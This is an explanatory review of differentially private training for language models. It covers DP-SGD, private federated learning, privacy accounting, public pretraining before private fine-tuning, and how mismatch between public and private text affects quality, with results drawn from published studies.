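# Using public and out-of-domain data in differentially private training of language models

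## What private training costs a language model, and where outside data enters

Differentially private training sets a mathematical limit on how much a finished machine-learning model can reveal about any one person whose data it was trained on. The limit matters for language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, because they can memorise passages and reproduce them later. The best training text for a phone keyboard is what people type on their phones. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) notes that this can include passwords, text messages and search queries.

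Differentially private training protects people's data by adding random noise during training. The noise makes the model worse, especially when few people supply the text. Developers therefore use outside data, meaning any training text that does not come from the intended application's private data. It may be public text, text from another application's users, or the output of another model.

### The guarantee

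Differential privacy (DP) compares two runs of the same randomised training procedure. One run uses a dataset D, the other a dataset D′ that is identical except that one person's data is missing or added. A procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome here is the complete set of trained parameters. Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so including one person's data makes any outcome at most about 10% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The factor is about 7.4 at ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

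The factor of 3,000 is a worst case. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an attacker who knows the model's parameters and controls all the rest of the training data. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, calls ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for machine learning. Above 10, according to the guide, the formal guarantee alone is not enough evidence of anonymity. Google's Spanish next-word model for its phone keyboard, an early deployment with a published guarantee, had ε = 8.9 for each device.

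A value of ε means little without its privacy unit, which is whatever the two datasets differ by. Record-level DP protects one training example, while user-level DP protects everything one person contributed. The difference is large for language data, since one person may supply thousands of examples and type the same secret in several of them. Converting a record-level guarantee to a user-level one by the standard method weakens it considerably. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case in which each person supplies at most 20 examples, and a guarantee of ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 per person. Text also has no natural record. Google's VaultGemma was trained with a guarantee for sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long document that spans several sequences gets weaker protection than a short one.

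### DP-SGD and its federated form

Language models ordinarily learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per model parameter that records how the prediction error would change if that parameter moved. It then shifts all parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. DP-SGD, in the version that Abadi and colleagues gave for deep networks, alters this loop:

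1. Draw a random batch, letting each of the N examples in with probability q = B/N, so that the batch holds about B examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Here ‖g‖ is the length of the vector (its norm) and C is the clipping norm, so short gradients stay as they are and long ones shrink to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add to every coordinate a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, and divide by B. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
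5. Take the step with this noisy average, and enter its privacy cost in a running account.

Clipping makes the noise effective. Without clipping, a single unusual example could produce a gradient too large for a fixed amount of noise to hide. After clipping, one example can change the sum by at most C, and noise in proportion to C masks a change of that size.

Federated learning trains one shared model across many users' devices without moving the raw text off them. This alone gives no DP guarantee, because the updates that devices send can leak information. McMahan and colleagues added clipping and noise in an algorithm called DP-FedAvg, and this combination is known as private federated learning. In each round, the server sends the current model to a sampled group of users, the cohort. Each device trains the model on its own text for several steps, subtracts the old parameters from the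 new ones and clips the difference to length at most C. The server sums the clipped updates, adds noise and divides by the cohort size. The guarantee holds at user level because the clip applies to a user's whole update, however much text produced it.

### How privacy costs add up

Four rules govern the accounting.

- **Post-processing.** Any computation on a DP output that does not touch the private data again costs no further privacy. Everyone who later uses or fine-tunes a private model benefits from this rule.
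- **Sequential composition.** Several DP steps on the same people's data cost at most the sum of their ε values and the sum of their δ values. Finer accounting methods give smaller totals.
- **Parallel composition.** Steps on disjoint groups of people together cost only as much as the most expensive one.
- **Amplification by sampling.** If a step uses a random fraction q of the people, its cost falls roughly by the factor q when ε is small, because an attacker cannot tell who took part.

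Ponomareva and colleagues give figures that show the combined effect of sampling and tight accounting. With a million examples, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, one pass over the data gives ε = 0.59. A hundred passes give ε = 4.62, less than eight times as much.

Those figures hold only if the sampling is truly random. Many teams shuffle their data but still report the stronger bound for random sampling, which the guide criticises. In federated learning, random sampling is hard to achieve because phones join only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced DP-FTRL for this situation. The method does not rely on amplification. It correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

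### Why small populations suffer

The server adds the same amount of noise to the sum whether 500 or 5,000 users contribute, but it then divides the result by a larger number when there are more of them.

With a clipping norm of 1, a noise multiplier of 1, a million parameters and a cohort of 500, the noise on each coordinate of the average update has standard deviation 1/500 = 0.002, so the full noise vector has length about 0.002 × √1,000,000 = 2. The signal is the average of the clipped updates. Its length is at most 1, and usually well below that because different users' updates point in different directions. The noise is therefore at least about twice as large as the signal. With a cohort of 5,000, the noise length falls to about 0.2. The model can still learn when the noise is larger than the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction each round and partly cancels over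 time, but progress is slow and the final model is worse.

A larger cohort increases the privacy loss in each round unless the population grows with it. Drawing 500 users from a population of 100,000 is a sampling rate of 0.5%, and drawing 5,000 raises the rate to 5%. Keeping the rate at 0.5%, and the privacy loss unchanged, requires a population of a million.

McMahan and colleagues faced this trade-off when they trained a next-word model with 1.35 million parameters on data from 763,430 users of the discussion site Reddit. With 100 users a round and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise destroyed accuracy; by the arithmetic above, it was almost twelve times as long as the longest permitted update. Accuracy was higher with larger cohorts, as the table shows for 5,000 rounds of training. Accuracy is the share of words for which the model's top guess was right.

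| Users per round | Noise length ÷ clipping norm | Accuracy | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.93 | 16.33% | 2.04 | 0.99 |
| 1,667 | 0.70 | 17.04% | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 17.49% | 4.63 | 1.15 |
| no noise | 0 | 17.62% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The accuracies are estimates because training with thousands of users a round took too much computation. The team instead trained with 100 users a round and added only the noise that the larger cohort would have needed, after checking that a real run with 1,250 users gave nearly the same curve. The two ε columns show that better accuracy more than doubles ε with about 750,000 users but barely changes it with 100 million.

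Small populations also make training slow. Koga, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Population Expansion for Training Language Models with Private Federated Learning*, modelled how long a server waits for enough devices to become available. For a cohort of C devices from a population of N, their upper limit on the expected wait is proportional to C/(N − C). At C = 5,000, cutting the population from a million to 100,000 makes that limit about ten times longer in each round, and training may take thousands of rounds. Their example is a voice assistant in Romanian or Swahili, for which few devices hold transcribed speech.

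### The loss in measured quality

The most common score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, so lower is better. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the prediction task with "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words.

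Koga and colleagues trained a small model at ε = 2 on transcripts from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, using the two cohort sizes from the worked example. Cohorts of 500 gave a perplexity of 320, and cohorts of 5,000 gave 241. The privacy budget and the population were the same in both runs, so the larger cohort needed a larger noise multiplier, but it still produced a much better model. In a real deployment, the larger cohort would have involved more waiting.

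Collecting the text centrally avoids the wait, but private training still adds noise. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which a model learned to write descriptions of table entries. Trained from scratch without privacy, the model scored 65.73 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. With a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 8), it scored 24.25.

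More data and more computing narrow the gap. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They tracked the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient, which is 0.002 in the example with 500 users. They found that the best model for a given amount of computing is typically at least ten times smaller with DP than without it. A bigger model has more coordinates that receive noise, and it uses computing that could have gone into bigger batches. Past a certain point, extra computing brings almost no improvement unless the privacy budget or the number of people also grows.

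VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, shows how far large batches and heavy computation can take private training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained it from the start with DP at ε = 2 on the 13 trillion tokens of Google's Gemma 2 data, using batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips. At that batch size, the length of the noise is only about 4% of the clipping norm, even with a billion coordinates. The model still scored 39 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, against 61 for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size, and 11 against 40 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so the noise does not explain the whole gap. The team found VaultGemma about as useful as a non-private model from five years earlier. They detected no memorised text when they prompted it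 with the openings of roughly a million training passages, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

Few developers have trillions of tokens from the people they want to serve. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024), an expert review that grew out of a 2022 workshop, observes that many large deployments settled for privacy budgets that offer little if any meaningful privacy. It lists public data among the main ways to improve the tradeoff between privacy and utility.

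### What kinds of outside data there are

Outside data varies in whether it needs protection and how close it is to the target, the private use for which the developer wants the model. Public data is data that the developer treats as needing no protection, which is a contestable choice where web pages hold personal details. Out-of-domain data comes from a different application or kind of text than the target, and it may well be private. Data is often both public and out-of-domain, so people use the terms interchangeably.

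Web text is the familiar example of data that is both public and out of domain. It is nearly unlimited and uses no privacy budget, but it reads little like a message to a friend. McMahan and colleagues compared a model trained on public social media posts with one trained on data closer to real keyboard use, and tested both on the keyboard data. Training on the social media posts lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, while adding noise with cohorts of 5,000 lowered it by 0.13. A small, noisy sample of in-domain text can therefore be more useful than a large, clean sample from another domain. A difference between source and target data in topics, style, vocabulary, or what tends to follow a given context is called distribution mismatch.

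If some users of the application agree to let the developer train on their text without noise, that text counts as public for privacy purposes, and it comes from the target application itself. But there is seldom much of it, and volunteers may write about different things from other users.

Koga and colleagues proposed typed messages as a source of training data for a speech model. Far more people type on a phone than dictate to its assistant, so the training population is larger, but the messages are as private as the speech and need the same clipping and noise. Typed messages resemble dictated speech more than encyclopedia text does, though people dictate somewhat differently from how they type.

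Text written by a publicly trained model needs no additional privacy protection if neither the model nor the prompts drew on the private data. The developer can partly control how closely the text resembles the private data by prompting for, say, chat messages in a given language or on a given subject. If the developer uses private data to improve the prompts or pick the best outputs, that step needs its own privacy budget.

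### Where outside data enters

Outside data is most often used before private training. The developer trains a model in the ordinary way on public text, then continues on the private data with DP. The public stage uses none of the privacy budget because it doesn't involve the private data. McMahan and colleagues recommended this in 2017 for practical use, with books, Wikipedia and web articles as sources, although they started their own experiments from random parameters because that is the harder problem. They still took their 10,000-word vocabulary from a separate collection of web and message-board text, since finding the common words in private text would have needed a private method too. The first stage can also use another application's private data, with DP applied to it. If the two groups of users do not overlap, parallel composition lets each stage use the full budget.

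Private training steps can also use outside data. The simplest way is to add public examples to each batch, so that each private example counts for less of the average. Ganesh and colleagues describe other uses, such as choosing the clipping with public gradients, or confining the noisy update to the few directions in which public gradients mostly vary. In the worked example with 500 users, noise in all million coordinates had length 2. Noise in only 10,000 directions would have length 0.2, the same reduction as from a cohort ten times larger. Confining the update helps only if the private gradients lie mostly in the same directions, because the projection discards the rest of the signal.

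Finally, outside data can replace private training altogether. The final model then learns only from outside text, which is labeled, selected or written with the help of noisy measurements of the private data. Training on this text causes no further privacy loss, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an early design of this kind called PATE. It splits the private data among many separate "teacher" models (250 in the original experiments), has them vote on labels for public examples, adds noise to the votes, and trains a "student" model on the result. McMahan and colleagues judged it unsuited to language models, because every word in the vocabulary would be a candidate in every vote. Designs for text use simpler measurements, such as how closely a public document resembles the private ones or which of several synthetic sentences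 is nearest to them.

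## Public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning

The standard recipe, public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning, leaves the whole privacy budget for fine-tuning. Developers may pretrain the model themselves or download a pretrained one. Either way, the privacy guarantee protects only the people whose text is used for fine-tuning.

A pretrained model already predicts ordinary English fairly well, so it needs fewer noisy steps to adapt to the private text than a randomly initialized model needs to learn English from scratch. Under a fixed privacy budget, taking fewer steps allows less noise in each one. Pretraining also helps non-private training, but it helps private training far more.

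### What pretraining adds with and without privacy

*Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls, 2020) reports an early test of this approach on language models. The public text was the Brown corpus, a collection that represents modern English, and 10,000 Reddit comments stood in for the private text. Each corpus held about 690,000 tokens. The models were simple feedforward networks that predicted the next word from the previous 20. The small one had hidden layers of 500, 250 and 50 units, and the large one was 20 times wider. The table gives their perplexity on other Reddit comments.

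| Training | ε | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown only | no private data used | 1,585 | 1,677 |
| Reddit only, without DP | no guarantee | 3,788 | 1,259 |
| Brown, then Reddit without DP | no guarantee | 1,038 | 1,019 |
| Brown, then Reddit with DP, low noise | 107 | 1,481 | 1,628 |
| Brown, then Reddit with DP, higher noise | 9.75 | 1,473 | infinite |

Without public pretraining, private training on Reddit gave useless models in every run. With it, private fine-tuning cut the small network's perplexity by only 7%, compared with 35% for the same fine-tuning without privacy. All these models were also very weak. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, reached a perplexity of 45 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same comments.

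The privacy guarantee in this experiment covers one sentence. Kerrigan and colleagues convert it to a guarantee per person by dividing ε by the number of sentences that person wrote, but the standard conversion multiplies ε by that number. For someone who wrote ten sentences, an ε of 9.75 becomes about 97.

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, applied the recipe to GPT-2 itself. One of their tasks was E2E, the table-description task on which private training from scratch did so badly, with more than 40,000 restaurant descriptions to learn from. Another was DART, which has more than 60,000 pairs and draws on more varied tables from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 on each task and also trained the same architecture from random parameters. Ganesh and colleagues set the BLEU scores side by side:

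| Task | Privacy | Pretrained GPT-2 | From scratch | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | none | 69.46 | 65.73 | 3.73 |
| E2E | ε = 8 | 63.19 | 24.25 | 38.94 |
| E2E | ε = 3 | 61.52 | 15.46 | 46.06 |
| DART | none | 42.78 | 26.79 | 15.99 |
| DART | ε = 8 | 35.06 | 7.77 | 27.29 |
| DART | ε = 3 | 31.03 | 3.00 | 28.03 |

On E2E, pretraining raises the score by less than 4 points in non-private training and by 39 points at ε = 8. Privacy at ε = 8 lowers the score of the model trained from scratch by 41 points and that of the pretrained model by 6. The contrast is smaller on DART, which is harder and where pretraining helps even without privacy. Privacy also lowers scores more on DART, where the pretrained model loses nearly 12 of its 43 points at ε = 3. Both benchmarks are public, so any overlap with GPT-2's web training text would inflate the pretrained model's scores. The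 scores are also dated, since GPT-2 is several generations old.

The result depended on unusual fine-tuning settings. At ε = 3, Li and colleagues got their best E2E scores, about 62, by combining a large batch with a large learning rate. The usual small values gave considerably worse results. Large batches reduce the effect of the noise, just as large cohorts do. The team also set the clipping norm so low that it shortened almost every gradient.

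Keeping the private task close to the pretraining task also helped. To classify a sentence as positive or negative, the researchers appended "It is" and a blank to the sentence, then compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" in the blank. This raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points over training a new classifier on top of the model.

In these experiments, larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones at the same ε because the knowledge they gained in pretraining outweighed the effect of adding noise to more coordinates. For private training from scratch, much smaller models work better.

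### A small model for phones

Language models that run in phone keyboards usually have fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with about 125 million for the smallest GPT-2. Developers often design them for particular devices, so a pretrained version may not exist. For *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore pretrained their own LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time. They used the news-like part of C4, a large public collection of web text, and training took more than a week on a single graphics processor.

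The target was Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer forum for programmers, with 342,000 users in the training data. Private federated learning ran for 1,600 rounds of 100 users each, and no user took part twice. The team used DP-FTRL, which does not depend on random sampling, and measured ε for each user. Accuracy is the share of tokens in a development set that the model predicted correctly.

| Starting point | Before private training | After, ε = 1.77 | After, ε = 18.71 |
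|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.00% | 20.48% | 24.45% |
| Pretrained on C4 news | 16.94% | 27.27% | 30.13% |

The news model scored 16.94% before any training on Stack Overflow text, even though news articles are very different from programming questions. That is not far below the score reached by 1,600 private rounds starting from random parameters. The private rounds then added another 10 points, so both the news data and the private data contributed substantially.

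On a separate test set of 16.5 million examples, the gain at ε = 1.77 was similar, from 20.68% to 28.01%. At ε = 18.71 it was only 1.8 points, because the model without pretraining did much better on that set (28.87%). The size of the gain at the weaker guarantee differed between the two sets, but in both the gain was larger when the noise was heavier. To check for overlap, the team compared C4's web addresses with Stack Overflow's post identifiers and found no match. This comparison would miss forum text quoted in a news article.

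Public data also supplied the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model predicts. Earlier work on private federated learning mostly used lists of whole words, sometimes compiled from the users' own text, which can itself require privacy budget. Wang and colleagues used the tokenizer of LaMDA, a large Google language model, which has 32,000 word pieces, and compared it with lists of the 10,000 and 32,000 most frequent words in the users' text. Under DP, the longer word list did slightly worse than the shorter one, perhaps because each extra entry adds parameters that receive noise. The public tokenizer has as many entries as the longer list but gave clearly higher accuracy, especially at ε = 18.71. It could also represent every word in the Stack Overflow data. The "random parameters" row in the table also uses this tokenizer, so that baseline still depends on outside data.

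### The two-phase explanation

Transfer of general knowledge explains why a pretrained model is better, but not why the E2E gain is ten times larger under DP. Ganesh and colleagues propose that training has two phases with different requirements. The model's error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the parameters. This landscape has many basins, some deeper than others, and training must first move towards a good basin and then descend to its lowest point.

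Near the starting point, the loss may slope only slightly towards the good basin, so privacy noise can easily send the model into a worse one. Reaching a good basin despite the noise takes many private examples. Once the model is inside a basin, the remaining optimization is simpler and tolerates noise. But the basin's lowest point depends on details of the private task that out-of-domain public data may not contain.

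Ganesh and colleagues relate the first phase to the selection problem of finding the k coins, out of d, that are most likely to land heads. Without privacy, about log d flips of each coin are enough for any k. With DP, each coin needs about √k times as many flips.

They then build a mathematical task in which neither data source is enough alone. The parameters form two blocks, θ₁ with p⁴ coordinates and θ₂ with only p, where p is any whole number. Each example is a pair of vectors, and the best setting of each block is the population average of the matching vector. The loss is

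ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + p · q(θ₁) · ℓ₂(θ₂).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ grow with the squared distance of each block from the example. The factor q(θ₁) equals 1 when θ₁ lies in a region S that contains the right answer, and it falls to 0 outside S. Training starts where q(θ₁) = 0, so θ₂ has no influence until θ₁ reaches S, which represents the good basin.

The difficulty comes from known limits on estimating an average. With n examples, the error without privacy is about 1/n, however many coordinates there are. Privacy adds a term of about k/(ε²n²) for k coordinates. Take ε = 1 and p = 10, with p = 10 public examples and p² = 100 private ones. Constant factors aside, the errors are:

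| Data | Error on θ₁ (10,000 coordinates) | Error on θ₂ (10 coordinates, weighted by 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 public examples | 1/10 = 0.1 | 10 × 1/10 = 1 |
| 100 private examples | 10,000/100² + 1/100 ≈ 1 | 10 × (10/100² + 1/100) = 0.11 |

The public examples are enough to find the right basin but not its minimum, and the private examples are enough to find the minimum only if training starts in that basin. Estimating θ₁ from the public examples and θ₂ from the private ones reduces the total error to about 0.2. The general theorem covers every p. Training on either source alone leaves an error that does not shrink as p grows, while ordinary training on the public examples followed by DP-SGD on the private ones reaches an error of order 1/p, up to logarithmic factors. The construction puts θ₂ on a much smaller scale than θ₁, so the private steps barely change the θ₁ learned from public data.

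A second theorem covers public data from a different distribution, in which the second vector is zero in every example. The public data is still enough to find θ₁, but no amount of it gives any information about θ₂. The 100 private examples alone are still not enough to find θ₁. Public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning succeeds as before.

The word "necessary" in the paper's title is stronger than the theorems justify. Ganesh and colleagues point out that p⁵ private examples, 100,000 in this case, would solve the original task with no public data. Their result is better understood as showing that a small amount of public data can replace a large amount of private data.

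The mismatch in the second theorem is also mild. It affects only θ₂, which the private data will correct, while the public examples for θ₁ match the private ones exactly. The argument would fail if public text led the model to the wrong basin. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple network, that the error after private fine-tuning rises as the features of the two datasets become less similar. The theorems also don't show that basins cause the separation. Ganesh and colleagues prove the same separation for a landscape with a single basin when the parameters are confined to a bounded region.

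### Experimental checks on the two phases

Two experiments in the same paper test the hypothesis on real networks. In one, the team trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, treating 2,000 as public and the rest as private. They divided 200 passes over the public images between the periods before and after private training. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before, though it improved little beyond about 100. The pattern was the same when the public data were 20,000 images from another collection, CINIC-10. In a variant without public data, they reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1, the difference was smaller, 46.7% against 46.3%.

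The other experiment used a speech recogniser and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The team trained one model without privacy on all the data, one privately from scratch, and one with non-private pretraining on 10% of the data and private fine-tuning on the rest. Both private models had ε = 9.8. The team then measured the error across the plane containing all three models. The pretrained model was in the same low-error basin as the non-private one, at a distance of 671. The model trained privately from scratch was 1,738 from the non-private one, and a ridge of higher error separated them.

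Neither experiment used a model that predicts text. The speech model's public and private data came from the same audiobooks, so their distributions matched. The map of its error landscape shows only one two-dimensional slice, computed on 128 recordings, so a ridge there does not rule out a path around it in other dimensions.

Wang and colleagues tested the order of the stages on a language model, and their results fit the hypothesis only partly. They varied when the Stack Overflow model trained on a random 0.08% of the news text. At ε = 1.77, accuracy was 25.41% with public training first, 26.73% with public training halfway through the private rounds, and 25.20% with it three quarters of the way through. If early rounds were always the most fragile, public training first should have given the highest accuracy. The result does not refute the hypothesis, because so little public text may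 not have been enough to complete the first phase, but the order of the stages is less settled for text than the image experiments suggest.

### Private fine-tuning of recent models

Private fine-tuning now works on open models with billions of parameters, but it still reduces quality considerably, by an amount that depends heavily on the settings. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with private fine-tuning at ε = 5 on four models. All used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The tasks were sorting news into four topics (AG News) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

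| Model | AG News, no DP | AG News, ε = 5 | MNLI, no DP | MNLI, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The largest model lost the least performance on both tasks, consistent with the earlier finding about size. VaultGemma, the only model also pretrained privately, fell to chance on MNLI. Clipping without noise barely hurt any model, so the noise caused the losses.

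These figures probably understate what is possible. Noor and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, using batches of 64 and a small learning rate, the combination that had worked poorly for Li and colleagues. In 2021, Li and colleagues got 86.4% on MNLI at ε = 3 from RoBERTa-large, an older model, using large batches and the full training set of just under 400,000 examples.

Private fine-tuning clearly protected email addresses and phone numbers planted in the training data. To test this, the models were prompted with the text that preceded each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA reproduced 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. After private fine-tuning, none of 9,600 attempts across the four models succeeded, even for items repeated 50 times, although the formal guarantee covers only a single copy.

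Researchers disagree about how much of the model to train. Li and colleagues found that updating every parameter worked about as well as LoRA. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, report that LoRA improves on full fine-tuning but that the gap to non-private training remains "substantial". Their method trains only a few layers. To choose them, it generates synthetic text with DP, tests candidate sets of layers on that text under simulated worst-case noise, and keeps the set that performs best. At ε = 5, it raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M from 64.99% to 67.34%. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) found that, on emails and newspaper text, full fine-tuning had the best perplexity without privacy, but its lead narrowed considerably under DP-SGD.

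New facts are harder to teach privately than a task or a style. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They chose GPT-J because its pretraining data is public and ends in 2020, so they could test it on newer articles. They then asked the model to write an article on each topic and measured the share of the claims in it that the real article supported.

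On recent AI products, the model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, so private fine-tuning gave no improvement. On science topics, which overlap more with the model's existing knowledge, the three scores were 52.1%, 56.1% and 53.5%. Private fine-tuning did not significantly damage knowledge from pretraining. At ε = 16, the private model often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but still made more false claims, so perplexity was not a reliable measure of factual accuracy.

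With a strong base model, fine-tuning may not help at all. In tests on medical questions from *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a medical corpus improved GPT-2 on three of four tasks, and adding privacy removed part of the gain. Qwen-3-0.6B, a much newer model, did better on every task before any fine-tuning. Its accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 57.4% to 26.8% after fine-tuning. A developer who compares only the private and non-private versions would not see that fine-tuning had lowered accuracy.

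In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) got more favourable results with smaller open models such as Pythia, which improved on the private task without a noticeable loss elsewhere. They also attacked the fine-tuned models to find out whether a given text had been in the private data. An attack score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. At ε = 8, the average score was 0.78 when the private text resembled the pretraining text and 0.73 when it did not. This modest difference reversed when they trained only the last layer.

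*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a review of the field, notes that a closer match between public and private data should give a better model, but makes it less plausible that the public data needs no protection. The review also says that large models pretrained on generic public text still appear to do well on private text of a different kind. For images, it is unclear whether pretraining still helps when the public and private data differ greatly.

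## How distribution mismatch does harm, and how much can be tolerated

Public text nearly always differs from the text a developer wants to model, but pretraining on it often helps anyway. How much it helps depends on the kind of difference and on how noisy private training would be without pretraining.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on news articles for use on a programmers' help forum. The articles discuss elections and football in long, edited sentences, while the forum posts discuss error messages in short, careless ones. If the same words still tend to follow any given context in both sources, statisticians call the difference covariate shift. Large models handle it fairly well because they can learn about both elections and error messages. A phone keyboard model with a few million parameters has less capacity. Pretraining reduces its average error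 on news, so it uses up parameters on phrases that are common in news, which the noisy private steps must then repurpose.

Differences in vocabulary or language also do harm because what the model has learned does not apply to the new words. Yin and Habernal (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing*, faced this problem with BERT, an older general-purpose language model. Its tokenizer may split a legal term such as "estoppel" into fragments that carry little meaning. They therefore also built a tokenizer from legal text, pretrained a new BERT with it on books and Wikipedia, and then continued training privately on legal documents. Because the tokenizer was built directly from the text they were treating as private, it left a gap in the privacy guarantee, and they knew of no good private substitute. The Stack Overflow experiments avoided this leak by using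 a public tokenizer, but both of their data sources were in English.

Mismatch is hardest to repair when the same context leads to different continuations in the public and private text. After "Python is a", programmers usually write "language" and zookeepers write "snake". Suppose "language" comes next 90% of the time in the private text and 20% of the time in the public text, and the developer mixes the two with nine public occurrences for each private one. The prediction that minimises the error on the mixture is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%. Mixing has biased the training objective, and adding more public text moves the prediction closer to 20%. A longer context often removes the conflict. A large model can use an earlier mention of a compiler, for example, to tell that a post is unlikely to be about snakes, but short messages contain fewer such clues.

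Distance measures tend not to distinguish between these differences. Marek and colleagues turned texts into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and computed the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of vectors has to move to coincide with another. The average distance from the Pile, the English collection used to pretrain their models, was 0.020 for company emails, 0.025 for chat conversations and 0.056 for German Wikipedia. The measure correctly puts German furthest away, but it could give a distance near zero for two collections that discuss the same subjects and give opposite answers.

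### Weighing bias against noise

A developer with a public model and a noisy private one may want to know how much weight to give each. Suppose the goal is to estimate the true log-probability of every possible passage under the private distribution. The public model's estimate is at a squared distance d² from the truth, and more public text from the same source does not reduce d². The private model's estimate is right on average but varies because of privacy noise and the limited number of people in the private data, so it has an expected squared error of σ².

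Now average the two, with weight β on the private estimate and 1 − β on the public one. The squared error of the average has a part from each estimate and a cross term, which multiplies the public error by the average private error. The private estimate is right on average, so the cross term vanishes and the error is

(1 − β)²d² + β²σ².

The slope of this expression with respect to β is −2(1 − β)d² + 2βσ². It reaches zero at

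β = d²/(d² + σ²),

where the error is d²σ²/(d² + σ²). That is smaller than both d² and σ², so with the right weight even a distant public source helps a little. The wrong weight can make it harmful, as the table shows for a fixed d² of 4.

| σ² | Public alone | Private alone | Equal weights | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 (β = 0.8) |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 (β = 0.5) |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 3.2 (β = 0.2) |

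When σ² = 1, weighting the two estimates equally gives a larger error than using the private estimate alone. When σ² = 4, equal weighting with the same public estimate halves the error. When σ² = 16, equal weighting gives a larger error than using the public estimate alone.

Wang and colleagues prove the equal-weight case in Theorem 5.1 and use it to justify a way of picking public documents. Equal weights give an error of (d² + σ²)/4, which is lower than the error from either source alone when d²/σ² is between 1/3 and 3. Their proof covers any weight, but they left finding the best one to future work.

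Tighter privacy raises σ² without changing d², so more distant public data becomes worth using. The privacy part of σ² grows roughly as 1/ε². Suppose that at ε = 1 the limited sample contributes 0.2 to σ² and the privacy noise contributes 0.8. At ε = 0.5 the noise part quadruples to 3.2, and σ² becomes 3.4. With d² still at 4, the best weight on the public estimate rises from 20% to 46%. The public data reduces the error by a fifth in the first case (from 1 to 0.8) and by nearly half in the second (from 3.4 to 1.8). Losing half the private users has a similar effect.

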